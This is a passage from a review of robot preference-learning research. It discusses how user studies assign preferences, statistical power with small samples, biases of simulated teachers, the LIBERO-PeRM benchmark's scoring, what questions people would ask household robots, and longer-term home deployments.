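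| Abi Nader and colleagues, QuickLAP main study | 15 non-experts | Simulated car with a real steering wheel | Experimenters |
| Lee and colleagues, FLEX | 12 from a university, 5 of them novices | Simulated arm | Experimenters |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian, CLIPR | 30 | None, only written options | Participants |
| Sethuraman and colleagues, navigation | 24 | None, only pictures of rooms | Participants |
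| Dennler and colleagues, Kuri's signals | 25 | Physical robot | Participants |

In the first six studies, the experimenters decided what people were supposed to want. These studies therefore measure how well people can convey a wish to the robot, not whether they get what they themselves want.

Experimenters assign preferences to participants so that there is a known right answer, which they need to calculate weight error and normalized reward. This also makes comparisons between methods fairer, because a question about the laptop would be wasted on participants who didn't care about it, however well the robot phrased it. *CRED* (2026), which tests a way of choosing comparisons, similarly tells participants that a robot can cross grass but may use more energy there.

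The experimenters assign participants preferences that the robot can represent or learn to represent. For example, nobody in the QuickLAP study had to teach the car to prefer the right-hand lane, a preference for which it has no feature.

Participants may also weigh the objectives differently from the preference they were assigned. In the explained-question study, they heard their four objectives in words, while the true reward gave each one an exact weight. They had to judge from three example paths how much the cup could tilt in exchange for more distance from the laptop. If someone gave the laptop more weight than it had in the true reward, the study would count some of their answers as errors.

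Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed one behaviour is best for everyone. They consider this realistic for driving, where people follow the same rules, but not for assistive robots or robots that move among people.

### Letting people follow their own wishes

Dennler and colleagues chose a task in which people could follow their own preferences instead of being told what to prefer. Kuri helps people find things around a room, and 25 participants designed the signals it uses to show that it is ready, searching, carrying the item or in need of help. For each signal, participants chose a video for Kuri's screen, a sound and a head movement from a database of over 8,000 options. They stopped when they were satisfied, then used the robot with their own signals while an experimenter controlled it.

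Participants could either pick a favourite from three signals at a time or search through up to a hundred and try out any that looked promising. On average, they answered 15 of the three-way questions, taking 27 seconds each, and tried out 73 signals from the search, taking 9 seconds each. The researchers used these searches to learn features that describe how people tell the signals apart.

To test those features, the researchers had 42 new people each rank ten sets of five behaviours. The fifth and tenth sets reused behaviours the person had ranked first in earlier sets, and the researchers treated the top choice in the tenth set as the person's true favourite. They also trained a reward model on 70% of each person's rankings and checked how well it predicted the rest. This kind of check doesn't require researchers to assign participants a preference.

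This standard is still imperfect, because the favourite is only the best of about 40 behaviours the person happened to see, and predicting someone's rankings isn't the same as satisfying them over time. Signals also suit this kind of study unusually well. In practical tasks, people tend to agree on a few effective behaviours, so there is less personal taste to learn.

### What 12 people can show

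Suppose each participant rates two methods on a seven-point scale, and the difference between their two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result (p < 0.05), the true average difference must be at least about

2.8 × 1.5 / √(number of participants)

For 12 people this is 1.2 points, and for 15 it is 1.1. An exact calculation for small samples adds about 0.1. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 71 people. In the main QuickLAP study, the full method scored 0.53 points higher for ease of use than corrections alone, but the difference wasn't significant. With this much variation, confirming a gap that size would take over 60 people, so the result doesn't show that the methods were equally easy to use.

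Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. If the true difference is half a point, a study with 12 participants has about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. To be statistically significant, the observed difference would have to be at least about 0.95 points, nearly twice the true one.

Twelve people can be plenty when an effect is large. In the explained-question study, the new prior raised normalized reward by about 3.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between participants. The design helped keep that variation small, because everyone had the same objectives and began with the same simulated demonstrations, which the researchers had generated once. Adding participants wouldn't show whether the result holds for other demonstrations. If people pursued their own wishes, their results would probably vary more, and doubling the standard deviation would quadruple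 the number of participants needed.

Small samples can also miss unusual people, such as left-handed users or someone with a waterproof phone. If a method fails for one user in ten, a study of 12 people has a 28% chance of including none of those users, and a study of 15 has a 21% chance.

Finally, testing many outcomes makes false alarms more likely. FLEX's participants rated it against two other methods on five scales, which makes ten comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. Lee and colleagues adjusted their p-values to account for this.

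### Simulated teachers and tidy sentences

Benchmarks often use simulated teachers programmed to make mistakes. Some are noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to choose the option they rate higher but don't always do so, and some also occasionally give the opposite of their intended answer. These errors are random, so they tend to cancel out over many answers.

Other errors don't cancel out. Suppose clip A earns rewards of 0, 0 and 2 at its three steps, and clip B earns 3, 0 and 0. B is better, by 3 to 2. But a forgetful teacher might count only a quarter of the first step's reward and half of the second's. A then seems worth 2 and B only 0.75, so this teacher picks B 22% of the time. A robot that treats these mistakes as ordinary noise will assign a higher and higher probability to A being better as it collects more answers.

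Merker and colleagues simulate inattention by having the teacher ignore certain features, though they note that real people may pay less attention to a feature without ignoring it. Their learning program uses nearly the same formula as the simulated teacher, and they tuned its settings on simulated feedback. The simulation therefore tests whether the program can learn from people who behave as it assumes, not whether real people behave that way. In the explained-question study, results from simulated and real users differed on whether explanations help under the standard prior.

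Simulated remarks can be misleading in a similar way. Whoever writes "steer clear of the cone" for a simulated driver knows that the car has a feature for cones. This helps explain why QuickLAP's language-only version did about as well as the full method in simulation but worse when non-expert drivers used it. It also did about as well as the full method with expert users in the pilot, so tests with experts may have some of the same bias as tests with simulated users.

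### Scoring the task and the preference separately

A benchmark can at least check whether a robot both completes a task and follows a preference. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds preferences to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. (This is a different Li from the one who led WatchAct.) The benchmark has 312 tasks and 37 preferences. Eight of the preferences concern the robot's motion, 14 concern how it handles an object, and 15 describe a user's tastes or habits.

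It has two measures. One is the success rate. The other gives each attempt a label of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for following the preference, and changes the label to 0 if the task failed:

preference satisfaction = average of (1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0) × label

Suppose a robot makes four attempts. Three succeed, with preference labels of 1, 1/4 and 0. The fourth follows the preference perfectly but counts as 0 because the robot drops the object. The success rate is 75% and preference satisfaction is 31%.

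The researchers tested six VLAs without training them on preferences. The best was π₀.₅.

| Kind of preference | Example | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.6% | Not applicable |
| Motion | Keep away from the stove | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| Handling | Pick up the mug by its handle | 100% | 25.0% |
| User profile | Prefers dairy products | 19.1% | 19.1% |

For motion and handling, satisfaction is exactly a quarter of the success rate, as we would expect if every successful attempt had received the label 1/4. That would mean π₀.₅ never properly followed the preference. The paper also reports an overall satisfaction of 37.9%, which can't be an average of the three categories because it is higher than all of them.

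Training on demonstrations of the preferences helped a lot. The last column below shows results for instructions that stated the preference less directly, such as "Guests will use them immediately" instead of "speed up".

| Training of π₀.₅ | Success without a preference | Satisfaction, preference stated separately | Satisfaction, preference worked into the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference tasks only | Not tested | 82% | 43% |
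| Ordinary tasks first, then preference tasks | 52% | 75% | 68% |
| Both mixed together | 91% | 84% | 70% |

The contextual test draws on a wider range of tasks, so the change in wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that a policy can do well when preferences are neatly labelled and much worse when they are worded as people might say them. The policy trained only on preference tasks also scored 28% when the objects were in a new layout.

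The policy had more trouble combining preferences. After learning two separately, it reached 25% satisfaction when asked for both. When a preference conflicted with the task, the policy completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. A policy earns no credit on the benchmark for noticing the conflict and asking the user about it.

Li and colleagues included only preferences that they could state in words and measure automatically. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in a real household, and the average rating was 8.35 out of 10. Motion preferences scored 9.25 and user profiles 7.73. The survey shows that someone might have these preferences, but none of the 15 people taught a robot their own preference or lived with the result.

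### What would users ask the robot?

People's preferences about robots include what they want a robot to explain. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions for the robots. The most common kind was about details of what the robot had done (21.4%). Another 12.6% were about its abilities, and 9.8% were "why" questions.

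Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each question. Questions about possible problems, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something, averaged highest, at 4.01. Questions about how the robot knew something averaged about 3.95. "Why" questions ranked second to last at 3.58, although much research on explaining robots focuses on them. The differences are modest, since every category scored above 3.5.

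Some of the questions were directly about preferences, such as how the robot decided where each toy should go. A robot with explicit preference weights or written rules can base its answer on them. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to the robot's records may make up an answer.

Participants with little experience of robots asked more about plain facts. Of their questions, 23.3% were about details of the task, compared with 15.7% for more experienced participants. However, nobody in the study used a robot, and participants saw each robot do each task only once. The researchers expect that people's questions might change as they get to know a robot.

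*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) also tests whether people understand what a robot has learned from them. Participants teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. A hidden second teacher also trains the robot, so participants can't assume that it knows only what they taught it. In some rounds, the robot states what it believes, and participants have to restate this in their own words before continuing. After each turn, they rate how much the robot has learned about each object.

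### Robots that stay longer than an hour

None of the studies in the comparison table followed people for weeks. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) explains that longer studies matter because people's engagement changes as the novelty wears off, and that they are rare because a robot in someone's home has to work with little supervision, cope with different rooms and networks, and recover from its own failures.

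In *Co-STAR* (2026), a robot led mental exercises for people with dementia in nine homes for a week. Participants completed 31 sessions, and six of the nine households reached the usual target of two a week. Technical faults often disrupted sessions more than a lack of motivation did. Four participants asked to keep the robot for longer, which is better evidence of satisfaction than a rating given after an hour in a laboratory. The researchers describe usability as high, citing an average of 4.53 on a questionnaire about attitudes to robots. If they used a seven-point version, as Wachowiak and colleagues did, that average is only just above the middle. One week is too short for the novelty to wear off, and the study didn't test preference learning.

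*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study in which people who care for older adults will teach a pair of robot arms in a realistic test home. The participants will have no background in robotics or computer science. Some will make three visits and others two, and on the last visit they will choose their own tasks. A language model will prompt them to clarify their descriptions and will comment on their plans, but no robotics expert will give them live feedback.

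The researchers will measure how well the robot does each task and how accurately participants estimate its performance. They have published the study design but no results. The robot will learn skills from demonstrations, without an explicit model of the person's preferences.
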